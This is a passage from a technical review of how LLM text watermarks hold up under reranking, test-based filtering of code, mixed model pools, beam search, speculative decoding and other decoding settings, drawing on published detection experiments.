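Verma and colleagues ran the detection test on three models, using conversational prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic built to train models to be helpful and harmless. The first three columns of figures below are their results. The last two are calculated from those results and show the change in the miss rate, with its standard error, and the highest miss rate that any selector could cause with two drafts.

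| Model and watermark | False positives | Misses, one draft | Misses, best of two | Change, in points | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B, green-list | 5.9% | 6.5% | 6.4% | −0.1 ± 1.1 | 12.6% |
| Phi-3-Mini, green-list | 10.1% | 10.4% | 8.9% | −1.5 ± 1.3 | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, green-list | 6.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% | +1.5 ± 1.1 | 11.8% |
| LLaMA-8B, Gumbel-max | 5.9% | 2.5% | 3.3% | +0.8 ± 0.7 | 4.9% |
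| Phi-3-Mini, Gumbel-max | 8.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% | +0.4 ± 0.9 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Gumbel-max | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.4% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that resampling does not hurt detection and that error rates typically change by less than one percentage point. Four of the six miss rates changed by less than that. Of the other two, one rose by 1.5 points and the other fell by 1.5, although the same reward model chose the outputs in both cases. No change is larger than 1.4 standard errors, so chance could account for all of them.

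The results show no clear effect, but they don't rule out a substantial one. For Qwen with the green-list watermark, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 3.7, and a rise that large would increase misses by more than half. The standard errors treat the two conditions as independent samples, although both used the same prompts. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would probably be more precise, but the paper gives only totals.

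In most rows, the results exclude the worst case, a selector that picks a missed draft whenever it can. Such a selector would have raised Qwen's green-list misses by 5.7 points, well outside the interval. For LLaMA with Gumbel-max, the worst case is a rise of 2.4 points, just outside the interval, which ends at 2.3. For Qwen with Gumbel-max, the rates correspond to about two missed texts before selection and three after, with a worst case of four. These counts are too small to distinguish a harmless selector from the most harmful one possible.

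All three Gumbel-max rates went up, by an average of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.4. Even if that rise is real, selection may not be the cause. Verma and colleagues do not say whether their single drafts used the original sampling rule or the modified one. If they used the original, the extra random draw alone would weaken the mark in the best-of-two texts.

The detection thresholds were also very loose. At a false positive rate of 5.9 percent, the detector flags one in seventeen unwatermarked texts, whereas the z = 4 threshold should flag about 3 in 100,000. A loose threshold makes a small loss of signal harder to see. If selection lowered the average detection score by a tenth of a standard deviation, a detector that missed 6.5 percent of watermarked texts would then miss about 7.9 percent. At a stricter threshold, the same loss could raise the miss rate from 50 to 54 percent.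 Schools, publishers and courts would need much stricter thresholds than those in the table, and the six changes might look different under them.

### From two drafts to sixty-four

The paper recommends two to four drafts but reports detection results only for two. Its appendices extend the reward, safety and truthfulness results to more drafts, more models and the second reward model, but give no detection results for these.

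The results for two drafts are a weak guide to the effect of a larger search. Under the normal model, Qwen's green-list result corresponds to a correlation ρ of about −0.2 between reward and detection score, and Phi-3's to about +0.15. Qwen's confidence interval allows values of ρ from roughly −0.6 to +0.1. If ρ is −0.2, best-of-64 would raise Qwen's miss rate from 6.1 to about 15 percent. The miss rate would be 40 percent if ρ is −0.6 and 4 percent if it is +0.1. The worst case for 64 drafts is 98 percent. These figures treat all prompts as alike, which they are not, but a more careful model would hardly narrow the range. That would require either many more prompts or a direct test at n = 64. The direct test would be better because it would not rely on the normal distribution far into its tail.

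A step-by-step search can also shift the output distribution much further than a single choice from a large batch. Choosing once among 64 finished drafts shifts it by at most about 3.2 nats. Writing an answer in 100 steps and keeping the better of two continuations at each step can shift it by up to 19 nats, because each choice adds up to 0.19. That is enough to make dozens of word choices follow the scorer's ratings. Whether this would weaken the watermark depends, again, on which text the scorer rates highly, and a test on finished chat answers gives little indication of how a step-by-step search would behave.

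Verma and colleagues also do not report answer lengths for the two conditions, and selection could improve detection on one model and harm it on another merely by changing length. They do report the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number, which usually falls as a body of text grows. With the green-list watermark on Phi-3, selection lowered the ratio from 0.123 to 0.118 and misses also fell, which would fit longer answers. With Gumbel-max on the same model, however, the ratio fell but misses rose slightly, so a lower ratio did not consistently accompany fewer misses.

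### Pools with unmarked drafts

So far every candidate has carried the watermark, so selection could only strengthen or weaken it. But many systems draw their candidates from several models. A company might send each question to two vendors, only one of which adds a watermark that the company's detector can read, and return whichever answer a judge model selects. If the judge selects the other vendor's answer, the company returns text with no watermark it can read. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on every provider applying a watermark, which is hard to enforce on open-source models that people run themselves.

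In such a pool, the selector can discard the mark by choosing the other vendor's answer. The worst-case formula then offers no protection, because every batch contains a draft that the detector would miss. How often the mark is lost depends on how often the selector prefers unmarked text. Researchers have measured this preference several times, usually to find out whether watermarks harm quality.

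In two early experiments, evaluators usually preferred text without a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a very strong green-list watermark in their 2023 study of watermark reliability, and human raters preferred the unmarked text in 109 of 177 ratings, or 62 percent. In *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking* (2023), Singh and Zou used a language model as the judge. They took 1,003 openings of up to 50 words from Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts, and had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model continue each one with and without a green-list watermark. GPT-3.5 then scored both continuations on seven qualities and picked a winner, with the order shuffled. It chose the unmarked text 67.4 percent of the time and the marked text 25.5 percent, and called the rest ties. The scores differed most on coherence, and GPT-3.5 judged the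 two texts equally accurate in more than half the pairs.

Those figures come from a strength of δ = 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55. At the more usual δ = 2, where the factor is 7.4, the judge was much worse at telling the texts apart. GPT-4, a better judge, was more sensitive at δ = 4, preferring the unmarked text in 75 percent of a sample of 200 news stories. A stronger selector may therefore discard more marked drafts if the watermark lowers their quality.

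Singh and Zou also tested the distortion-free watermark of Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, with nearly the same result: unmarked text was preferred 67.5 percent of the time and marked text 25.3 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics, because an unbiased watermark should leave any judge indifferent when results are averaged over keys. But Singh and Zou used a single key throughout, and the guarantee does not apply to each key individually. The marked and unmarked texts may also have differed in some other part of the set-up. A small neural network learned to tell them apart with more than 80 percent accuracy, so there was some systematic difference, but the experiment does not show that readers generally dislike text with unbiased watermarks.

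### The Gemini test and a judge that preferred marked text

Dathathri and colleagues tested the SynthID-Text watermark with far more data. Google sent a random fraction of Gemini chatbot queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up share of ratings differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down share by 0.02 percent. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant.

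Users in that test saw one response at a time, whereas a selector chooses among several. A smaller experiment came closer to this by having raters compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Google's Gemma 7B model side by side, on 3,000 questions that asked for an explanation. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. If there had been no ties, 3,000 comparisons would normally have been enough to detect a preference of 52 to 48.

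The theory predicts the Gemini result because Google used the unbiased form of SynthID-Text, with a guarantee that covers each response as a whole. The result does not extend to the biased form, which reduces quality somewhat.

A judge can even favour the marked text. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) designed a watermark that encodes an identifying number in short texts such as product reviews. They asked Gemma 4, a more recent Google model, which of two texts was more believable as a real person's review or social media post. It preferred the marked text by 49.0 to 39.7 percent at 127 tokens and by 53.7 to 43.4 percent at 200 tokens.

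The difference may have little to do with the watermark. The marked texts were generated with a very strong bias (δ = 6) and by always choosing the highest-scoring token, while the unmarked texts were generated by random sampling at a low temperature. The texts therefore differed in how tokens were chosen as well as in the watermark. The sample may also have been small. Janas and colleagues analysed about 150 texts per condition when they measured word variety with the same generating model and prompts. If the judge saw a similar number of pairs, a gap of nine or ten points is only about 1.2 standard errors.

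Their other measurements show that the effect of selection depends heavily on the selector's criterion. On a different model, the same watermark raised median perplexity from 4.2 to 9.6, which means that the marked text was much harder for a language model to predict. A selector that ranks drafts by likelihood would therefore usually reject the marked ones, even though a judge of authenticity might slightly favour them.

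### A mixed pool worked through

Suppose a company sends each question to two equally capable models, and only the first adds a watermark. A judge then picks one of the two answers. The detector is the one from the earlier example, which misses 6.7 percent of watermarked texts and almost never flags unwatermarked ones.

If the judge has no preference about the mark, as the Gemini results suggest for unbiased SynthID-Text, the marked answer wins half the time and the detector flags about 47 percent of the returned texts. With the preferences that Singh and Zou measured at δ = 4, and with ties split evenly, the marked answer wins 29 percent of the time and the detector flags 27 percent. With the preferences from Janas and colleagues' shorter texts, the detector flags 51 percent. The detector works equally well in all three cases, and the rates differ only because different numbers of marked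 texts reach it.

A preference has more effect when the pool of drafts is larger. If quality scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, Singh and Zou's figures imply that the watermark lowers quality by about 0.8 standard deviations. The best draft would then be marked 21 percent of the time in a pool of four marked and four unmarked drafts, but only 13 percent of the time in a pool with 32 of each. The percentage falls because the best of many drafts comes from the upper tail of the scores, where even a modest difference in averages leaves the lower-scoring group with few drafts.

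An unbiased watermark avoids this penalty only if the marked drafts also vary as much as unmarked ones. Gumbel-max with a single key produces four identical drafts, which count as one. In a pool with four different unmarked drafts of equal average quality, the marked text therefore wins one time in five instead of one in two. SynthID-Text loses only some variety. Users who rate one response at a time would not notice that loss, but it would slightly lower the chance that the best draft in a large pool is marked.

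In practice, the two models will rarely be equally good, and the difference between them may matter more than the watermark's effect. If the judge prefers the unmarked model's answers 80 percent of the time because they are more accurate, the detector flags at most about 19 percent of the answers the company returns, even if the watermark has no effect on quality.

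## Experiments that keep only code that passes its tests

Coding agents select outputs mainly by running unit tests, short programs that check whether a function returns the right results. When researchers measured watermark detection in code that passed its tests, it had fallen much further than it did with Verma and colleagues' reward model, even though tests ignore wording and a reward model responds to phrasing.

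### Detection in all code and in passing code

Fernandez and colleagues took 164 items from HumanEval and 974 from MBPP, two public collections of short Python exercises with tests. Each item combined a task description with a correct solution. A Llama model rewrote it with a Gumbel-max watermark, and a script restored the name of the main function if the model had changed it. They then measured detection at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, first for all the rewritten programs and then for those that passed. These are the results at a temperature of 1.4:

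| Model | Share that passed | Detected, all code | Detected, passing code | Detected, failing code (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 16% | 72% | 29% | 80% |
| Llama 3B | 53% | 34% | 13% | 58% |
| Llama 8B | 71% | 41% | 29% | 70% |
| Llama 70B | 90% | 0% | 0% | under 5% |

The last column follows from the other three. If a share s of programs pass, the detection rate among failures is

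(rate for all − s × rate for passing) / (1 − s)

For the 8B model this is (0.41 − 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.29, or about 70 percent, assuming the rates are pooled across both collections.

The 8B model's miss rate rises from 59 percent for all code to 71 percent for passing code. In theory, a filter with the same pass rate (w = 0.71) could raise the miss rate to at most b/w = 0.59/0.71, or 83 percent, so the tests caused about half of the largest possible increase.

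The 1B model has the largest drop mainly because so many of its programs fail. The correlation between passing and being detectable is similar in the three smaller models, at −0.42, −0.47 and −0.38.

At a temperature of 1.0, the gap nearly vanishes. Removing the failed programs lowers detection from 3 to 1 percent for the 1B model and from 4 to 3 percent for the 8B model, and leaves it at 1 percent for the 3B model and zero for the 70B model. These rates are too low to show much of a loss. The median p-value, which would be 0.5 for unmarked text, is more informative because it can change even when few programs cross the detection threshold. For the 8B model it is 0.18 with or without the failures, but only 8 percent of that model's programs failed, so removing them could hardly change it. For the 1B model, where 41 percent failed, removing them raises the median from 0.25 to 0.31, which is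 weaker evidence of a watermark.

The gap widens with temperature because failures become more common and easier to detect. For the 1B model, the calculated detection rate among failures is about 6 percent at a temperature of 1.0, 34 percent at 1.2 and 80 percent at 1.4.

### Why failing code carries a stronger mark

Fernandez and colleagues consider the detection rate for passing code the better measure of a watermark's power. They explain that failing code often degenerates into repeated code, or into text that runs on after the function, which artificially raises the detection rate. The detector correctly flags this watermarked output, but nobody would have used it. To that extent, the detection rate falls only because the tests remove strongly marked, unusable output, and the usable drafts remain as detectable as before.

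They don't say how many failures were degenerate. If the detector flags every degenerate program and flags other failures as often as passing code, degenerate output would have to make up 58 percent of the 8B model's failures and 72 percent of the 1B model's to explain each model's whole gap.

The 1B figure is believable. At a temperature of 1.4, the 1B model's median p-value was below one in a billion over all its programs but 0.03 for those that passed. An 80-token function, the average length in MBPP, could reach a p-value that low only if its tokens typically had a probability of about a third. Working code is far more predictable than that, so many of the failed programs must have been very long or close to random. The 8B model's median rose much less, from 0.005 for all programs to 0.015 for those that passed.

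Exact repetition should not raise the score by much if the detector counts each distinct run of tokens once, as Fernandez and colleagues recommend. Repetition that changes a name or number each time still adds evidence, as does rambling text.

The watermark may also cause some of the loops. Gumbel-max reuses its random numbers whenever the same few tokens recur, so it tends to pick the same next token again, as Sander and colleagues note in *TextSeal*. They consider such repeats rare when the numbers depend on three or more preceding tokens, but Fernandez and colleagues used two. Using more preceding tokens might have produced fewer degenerate programs and a smaller gap.

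One of the published examples fails in a different way. The task is to find the path through a grid with the lowest total. The 8B model rewrote the solution at three temperatures. At 0.8, it added many comments, and the 414-token program passed its tests, with a p-value of 0.21. At 1.2, it wrote 256 tokens that also passed, with a p-value of 0.03. At 1.4, it wrote 302 tokens that failed the tests, with a p-value of 8 × 10⁻¹¹.

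The failing program doesn't repeat itself. It has strange names, such as "databaseOfDiscountedValues" for a table named "tc" in the original, and these unlikely tokens help explain the strong watermark. The bug is in the loops, which run to the full size of the grid instead of stopping at the target cell, so the program tries to read a fourth row in a grid of three.

Both oddities plausibly have the same cause. At a high temperature the model picks unlikely tokens more often throughout the program, which is harmless in a variable name but can break the program in a loop limit. Drafts with fewer unlikely tokens are therefore more likely to pass the tests, and they carry weaker watermarks. Selection causes this part of the loss by favouring predictable code, as the theory suggests. An agent that discarded this program and sampled again would probably get a weaker watermark, whereas one that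 corrected the loop limits would keep nearly all of the original watermark.

Length could also contribute, since text after the program gives the detector more tokens to score. But in the grid example, the longest version had the weakest watermark, because its extra comments mostly restated the code in predictable words.

### Separating the explanations

The comparison also mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose there are two problems, and within each, passing and failing drafts are equally detectable. The easy problem has a short, predictable solution. Its drafts pass 90 percent of the time, and the detector flags 10 percent of them. The hard problem has a longer solution. Its drafts pass 10 percent of the time, and the detector flags 70 percent of them. If each problem has the same number of drafts, the detection rate is 40 percent for all drafts but only 16 percent for passing drafts, because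 nine in ten passing drafts come from the easy problem.

A retry loop, by contrast, keeps working on the hard problem until a draft passes, so it returns one program for each problem and the detection rate stays at 40 percent. Fernandez and colleagues filtered their programs without running such a loop. They describe regenerating failed code until it works as cumbersome and note that it needs tests, but coding agents do this routinely.

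Comparing drafts for the same problem could separate these effects. The watermarked model would write perhaps fifty drafts for each problem, using a new key for each draft so that the drafts differ. The researchers would run the tests on every draft and compare the passing drafts with all drafts for the same problem, giving every problem equal weight, to remove the effect of difficulty.

Researchers would then cut off everything after the end of the function and score the drafts again. Any part of the gap that disappears came from trailing text. They would also score each draft under a wrong key to see whether repetition causes falsely high scores, since no text should score highly under a key that wasn't used to write it. They could compare the average score per token to remove the effect of length. They could also use the model's token probabilities to calculate each draft's expected score,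 which would show how much of the remaining gap comes from predictability.

Finally, comparing the first draft with the first passing draft would measure how a retry loop affects the watermark. The existing benchmarks are large enough for this. With 1,138 problems, a fall from 41 to 29 percent would be about six standard errors.

### Why correct code has little signal to lose

Keeping only code that passes its tests does not weaken the watermark in the 70B model's output, because that code barely carries the watermark even before filtering. Even at a temperature of 1.4, the median p-value is 0.36. Evidence grows with the square root of length, so a typical program would need to be about 80 times longer to reach the 0.1 percent threshold.

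Large models are more certain of the next token, and code leaves them few choices anyway. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "import numpy as", which "np" almost always follows, so the entropy at that point is only 0.048. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) proves that no distortion-free watermark can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. A detector that catches every marked program at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent needs at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of evidence. An 80-token program in which every token was as predictable as "np" would contain only 3.8 nats, so no distortion-free watermark could make it reliably detectable. Repeated runs of tokens add no evidence, because the detector counts each run only once.

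Sampling settings can reduce the freedom further. Fernandez and colleagues used top-p sampling, which here kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 96 percent and its only alternative 4 percent. At a temperature of 1.0, top-p discards the alternative, so the position carries no signal. At 1.4, the first token's probability drops to 91 percent and top-p keeps both tokens. The position then carries some signal, but there is a 9 percent chance of getting the alternative, which may be a mistake. A higher temperature adds signal and errors at the same positions, and tests then remove many of the programs with errors.

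The task in this experiment was also very tightly specified, because the model was given a correct solution and could change little except names, comments and layout. An agent that starts from a bug report can choose its own approach, which leaves more room for a watermark.

### Watermarks designed for code

Tests and watermarks conflict partly because biased schemes force unsuitable tokens into code. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that should return a sum. After "return", the model's most likely token was "sum", but the green-list watermark had put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list, so the model wrote "mean" and the program was wrong.

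A test suite would reject that draft and accept one with "sum", so at this position it selects for the red token. With γ = 0.25, replacing one green token with a red one lowers the z-score by 0.33 in a 50-token program but by only 0.16 in a 200-token text. The programs in this study were short, averaging 59 tokens on HumanEval and 49 on MBPP.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, SWEET, applies the green list only where entropy exceeds a threshold, and the detector counts only those positions. The model can then write "sum" without interference wherever it is confident. On HumanEval, StarCoder solved 33.4 percent of problems on the first attempt without a watermark, 32.6 percent with SWEET, and 25.3 percent with the plain green list at a comparable level of detectability.

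SWEET should also make tests less harmful to the mark, because it concentrates the signal in places where several tokens would work. As Lee and colleagues raised the threshold, the share of names among the marked tokens rose from 26 to 63 percent. Test results rarely depend on the names of local variables and never on comments, which also carry some of the signal. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) reports that deleting comments can greatly weaken SWEET and a related method. A mark in names and comments is therefore fairly safe when code is selected by tests, but tidying the code could weaken it.

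Lee and colleagues report the pass rate and the detection rate separately, so their results do not test this prediction. With SWEET on HumanEval, the detector flagged 83.5 percent of watermarked programs at a false positive rate of up to 5 percent, but only about a third of the programs passed their tests. If both rates describe the same set of programs, the detection rate among passing programs could be anywhere from 49 to 100 percent. On MBPP, the corresponding version of SWEET had a detection rate of 59.0 percent and a pass rate of 33.8 percent, so under the same assumption the detection rate among passing programs could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

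Later work mostly has the same gap. Detecting SWEET requires a language model to recalculate the entropy, so Gu and colleagues trained a small network of 130 million parameters to predict whether entropy is high or low. On HumanEval, their method detected 78.7 percent of programs, almost the same as SWEET, with a pass rate of 29.4 percent. They rank methods by a score that averages relative pass rate and detection. A method could score well even if few programs both worked and carried a clear mark.

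*RMCW* (2026) compares four watermarks on MBPP using an 8B Llama model and reports correctness and detection separately. All four lowered the pass rate, three of them to between 34.5 and 36.6 percent and the fourth to 13.3 percent, so most of the marked programs failed their tests under every watermark.

*SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the watermark into the model. During training, the model wrote several programs for each prompt and received a reward that combined test results, weighted 0.6, with the score of a separate detector network, weighted 0.4. This raised the pass rate on HumanEval from 55.2 to 58.2 percent. Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that a random marked program scores higher than a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was 0.73 on HumanEval and 0.91 on MBPP, but neither figure is restricted to programs that pass their tests.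 The HumanEval result is compatible with an AUROC as low as 0.53 for passing programs.

That possibility matters more for a learned detector than for one with a fixed formula. The SWaRL detector learns to distinguish the model's programs from reference code. Since the model still fails more than 40 percent of these exercises, the detector could partly be recognising faulty code, which would not help it with programs that pass.

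*MATRIX* (2026) instead marks the program after the model has written it, using transformations that preserve what the code does. Pass rates stayed the same on HumanEval and MBPP and fell by 0.14 percent on APPS. These figures don't measure detection in passing code, but they suggest that tests would rarely reject a program because of its mark. Testing could still favor short, simple programs, which may pass more often and offer fewer places to hide a mark.

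Fahad, Fuad and Sakib (2026), in *PromptMark*, come closer to measuring detection in working code. They prompt a commercial model to begin names and comments with letters from a secret list, and they count a program as watermarked only if it passes its tests and has a low enough p-value, so failing code could not inflate the detection rate. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash on HumanEval, they report a detection rate of 90.0 percent, which is higher than the pass rate of 88.9 percent. Under their rule, the detection rate therefore cannot be a share of all programs. It may be a share of the passing ones, but they don't say so.

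Fernandez and colleagues ran detection only on correct programs when they compared watermarks on the 8B model. Gumbel-max gave the best balance of correctness and detection, but no method combined a high pass rate with a high detection rate. SWEET performed much like the plain green list, and with both methods the pass rate fell steeply as the watermark grew stronger.

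## Detection under ordinary decoding settings

The decoder, the software that turns a model's probabilities into text, rejects candidates while the model is still writing, whereas a test suite rejects finished programs. Users never see the candidates the decoder rejects. Some decoders search for likely text, and others are designed to generate text faster. Whether a watermark becomes easier or harder to detect depends on what the decoder optimises and whether the watermark is part of how it scores candidates.

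### Beam search

When a watermarked model uses beam search, detection depends heavily on whether the decoder ranks partial texts by the original probabilities or the watermarked ones.

Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, with a green-list watermark at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, so that each word is green half the time. Ordinary sampling picks a green word 69 percent of the time. A decoder that always takes the word with the higher watermarked probability picks green 75 percent of the time, because the bias is large enough to rank either word first when it is green and the other is red, so the decoder picks red only when both words are red. A decoder that ranks by the original probabilities always takes the 0.6 word, which is green 50 percent of the time, the same rate as in unmarked text.

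Ranking by watermarked probabilities has a limit. A δ of 2 cannot lift a green word past a red one with a probability above 88 percent. If the likelier word has a probability of 0.9, the decoder takes it every time, and the share of green words is 50 percent, compared with 61 percent under sampling. This kind of search therefore strengthens the mark where the model is undecided and removes it where the model is confident. (Real beam search compares whole partial texts, so it can accept an unlikely word that leads to a likely sentence.)

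Fernandez and colleagues tested both rankings by having a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite passages from Dickens with three, five or ten beams. In both cases the candidates came from the watermarked probabilities, so even the original ranking chose among words that the watermark had already made more likely. Beam search gave better text at the same watermark strength for all four schemes they tried, including the green list and SynthID-Text, and the watermarked ranking helped most. They could not use beam search with Gumbel-max, which offers only one token at each step.

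However, their measure of quality favours beam search. They scored each rewrite by how predictable it was under another language model, and beam search selects predictable text. The results are good evidence that beam search need not make detection less reliable, but weaker evidence that readers would prefer the output.

Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking*, compared ordinary sampling with five-beam search on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are marked with the share of marked texts that the detector flags. If half the texts are marked, a detector that flags everything scores 0.667. On unedited text every scheme scored at least 0.98 under both decoders, which leaves little room for a difference. After editing, the scores changed as follows:

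| Watermark | Synonyms swapped | Paraphrased | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.980 → 0.998 | 0.878 → 0.940 | 0.824 → 0.975 |
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 0.985 → 1.000 | 0.885 → 0.954 | 0.864 → 0.939 |
| SIR (bias set by the meaning of the context) | 0.945 → 0.977 | 0.879 → 0.912 | 0.810 → 0.790 |
| Wong and colleagues' trained watermark | 0.985 → 0.995 | 0.916 → 0.962 | 0.978 → 0.995 |

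Beam search raised eleven of these twelve scores, probably because all four schemes alter the logits and standard software then ranks the beams by the altered values. The stronger mark makes no visible difference until editing removes part of it.

The largest gain, for the green list under copy-paste edits, is too big to be chance. When Wong and colleagues repeated that test five times with ordinary sampling, the scores ranged only from 0.832 to 0.847. SIR's fall of 0.020 is much less certain. They did not repeat the test for SIR, but Unigram's five scores had a standard deviation of 0.017, and two single runs with that much variation would often differ by 0.020. The table is therefore firm evidence that beam search can strengthen a mark, but it only suggests that beam search can weaken one.

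### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding selects tokens to save time. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Let Q be the draft model's probability for a token and P the large model's. The decoder accepts a proposed token with probability P/Q, or always if P is larger than Q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and draws a replacement from the tokens where P is larger than Q, with probability proportional to P − Q. If it accepts every draft, the large model adds one more token. The result has exactly the same distribution as text sampled from the large model alone.

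The watermark can still weaken. *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten candidate words. The draft model gives the first word a probability of 0.4 and the large model gives it 0.1, while the large model gives each of the other nine a higher probability than the draft model does. The decoder therefore accepts the first word a quarter of the time it is proposed and always accepts the others, so it accepts 70 percent of proposals overall.

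With Gumbel-max, the key determines which word the draft model proposes. If it proposes the first word, an ordinary random number decides whether that word stays, and nobody can reconstruct that number from the key. He et al. measure a watermark's strength by how much information the key provides about the chosen word. The maximum is the entropy of the large model's probabilities, 2.15 nats in this example. By this measure, the strength works out at 1.45 nats if the replacement is also an ordinary random draw, and 1.92 nats if the key determines the replacement, as in the method Google published for SynthID-Text.

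A decoder can keep all 2.15 nats by giving both models the same keyed random numbers and accepting a drafted word only if the watermarked large model would have chosen it too. In the example, the two models choose the same word 63 percent of the time, so the decoder accepts fewer drafts. If every position had these rates and the draft model proposed four tokens at a time, each pass of the large model would yield 2.4 tokens on average instead of 2.8.

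Hu and Huang (2024), in *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models*, proved that no method can achieve both the highest acceptance rate and full watermark strength for every pair of models. They treat strength as all or nothing, counting a watermark as preserved only if every word follows the distribution the watermark would have given it without the draft model.

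He and colleagues remove the trade-off by also deriving the acceptance number from the key. The key then determines the proposal, the decision and the replacement, so the strength is the full 2.15 nats. The acceptance rate remains 70 percent because the keyed number is still equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chosen word may differ from the one the original watermark would have picked, so Hu and Huang's theorem still holds under its stricter definition. But the looser definition is more useful for detection, which requires only a link between the words and the key.

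The detector also has to infer which random numbers produced each word, because the final text doesn't show this. Keyed acceptance helps because a low acceptance number means the draft word was probably kept. For Gumbel-max, He and colleagues use the draft's random number when the acceptance number is below a cut-off and the replacement's when it is above, and they tune the cut-off on 1,000 texts. The earlier approach was to guess between the two based on the average acceptance rate.

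The tests used two pairs of models. With four drafts per round, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model produced 2.10 tokens per pass both with and without the Gumbel-max watermark. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the new detector found more watermarked texts than the old one, and at 200 tokens it came close to a detector given the source of every word. The watermark added some computing time. With two drafts, the Llama model needed 17.0 milliseconds per token with the watermark and 15.0 without it. Watermarked text without speculative decoding took 22.1 milliseconds per token.

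### How much detection falls in practice

In the ten-word example, random acceptance costs about a tenth of the signal when the key determines the replacements. The loss in practice can be much larger, as Sander and colleagues found when they tested *TextSeal2*, their own watermark, against four others. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions, with a much smaller Qwen model proposing eight tokens at a time. These are the shares of 200-token answers detected at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, with the settings adjusted so that each scheme gave equally varied answers:

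| Watermark | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

The miss rate for SynthID-Text rises from 11 to 50 percent under a routine decoder setting that speeds up generation. The setting leaves the distribution of the text unchanged, so a company that checked only the quality of its answers would not notice the drop in detection. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, best-of-two selection, in which a reward model chooses between two finished answers, changed detection by at most 1.5 points. A speed setting can therefore affect detection far more than this kind of selection.

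For the first four schemes, the decoder drew each replacement under a separate key. The tokens that end each round of drafting, most of them replacements, made up 37 percent of the text. The detector cannot distinguish these tokens from accepted drafts, so it has to combine the evidence from both keys. The replacements also counted as evidence against the watermark. In AutoMark, which is based on Gumbel-max, their average score under the draft key was 0.84, compared with 1 for unmarked tokens. A replacement tends to have a low random number under the draft key because the draw with that key had already chosen a different token.

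TextSeal2 avoids this by reusing what is left of the draft's random numbers. Gumbel-max works like a race in which each word v runs a distance of −ln R_v at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish becomes the next token. When the draft word finishes, the distances the other words have left follow the same distribution as the distances at the start, because exponential random variables are memoryless. The decoder can therefore run another race over the remaining distances, with speeds that depend on both models' probabilities, to decide which drafts to keep and which word follows them. With this method, the final word of each round scored 1.34 on average, compared with 1.42 for accepted drafts.

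Sander and colleagues designed the winning method, and they had to rebuild textGrain, OpenAI's watermark, because its code is not public. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), textGrain combines the green list's varied output with the unbiasedness of Gumbel-max and explicitly limits how much of the model's freedom the key may take up. In the same test, OpenAI's own recipe for speculative decoding raised textGrain's detection rate from 67 to 84 percent but produced 5 percent fewer tokens per round, which slows generation.

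A better detector can recover part of the loss. When Sander and colleagues gave more weight to tokens where the model had more freedom, detection under speculative decoding reached 95 percent for TextSeal2, 87 percent for TextSeal and 76 percent for textGrain. They did not compare this method with He and colleagues' keyed acceptance, so it is unclear which works better.

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes*, regain speed by proposing several drafts for the same position. The key and the large model determine every token, and the draft model affects only how many tokens each round produces. With more drafts, a match is more likely, so the large model accepts longer runs without weakening the watermark. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that speed still trades off against watermark strength for any fixed number of drafts. Extra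 drafts also require more computation from the draft model.

### Temperature, repetition penalties and detectors of style

Some detectors use features of machine writing and need no embedded mark. DetectGPT, for example, compares the probability a language model gives to a text with the probabilities it gives to slightly altered versions. Simpler detectors flag text to which a language model gives unusually high probability. Decoding settings directly change these features, and the same change in settings can make text easier for these detectors to identify but harder for a watermark detector, or the reverse.

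Suppose the model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A predictability detector uses these original probabilities to measure surprise, −ln p, and lower surprise suggests machine-written text. The SynthID-Text detector tests for an average above 0.5, and Chen and colleagues prove a formula for the expected value after one tournament round. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of words already in the text. The last row assumes that the most likely word has appeared before and that the penalty divides its logit by 1.2, from 10 to 8.3.

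| Setting | Average surprise | SynthID-Text average |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.90 | 0.635 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.587 |
| Always the likeliest word | 0.51 | 0.500 |
| Temperature 1, repetition penalty | 1.26 | 0.643 |

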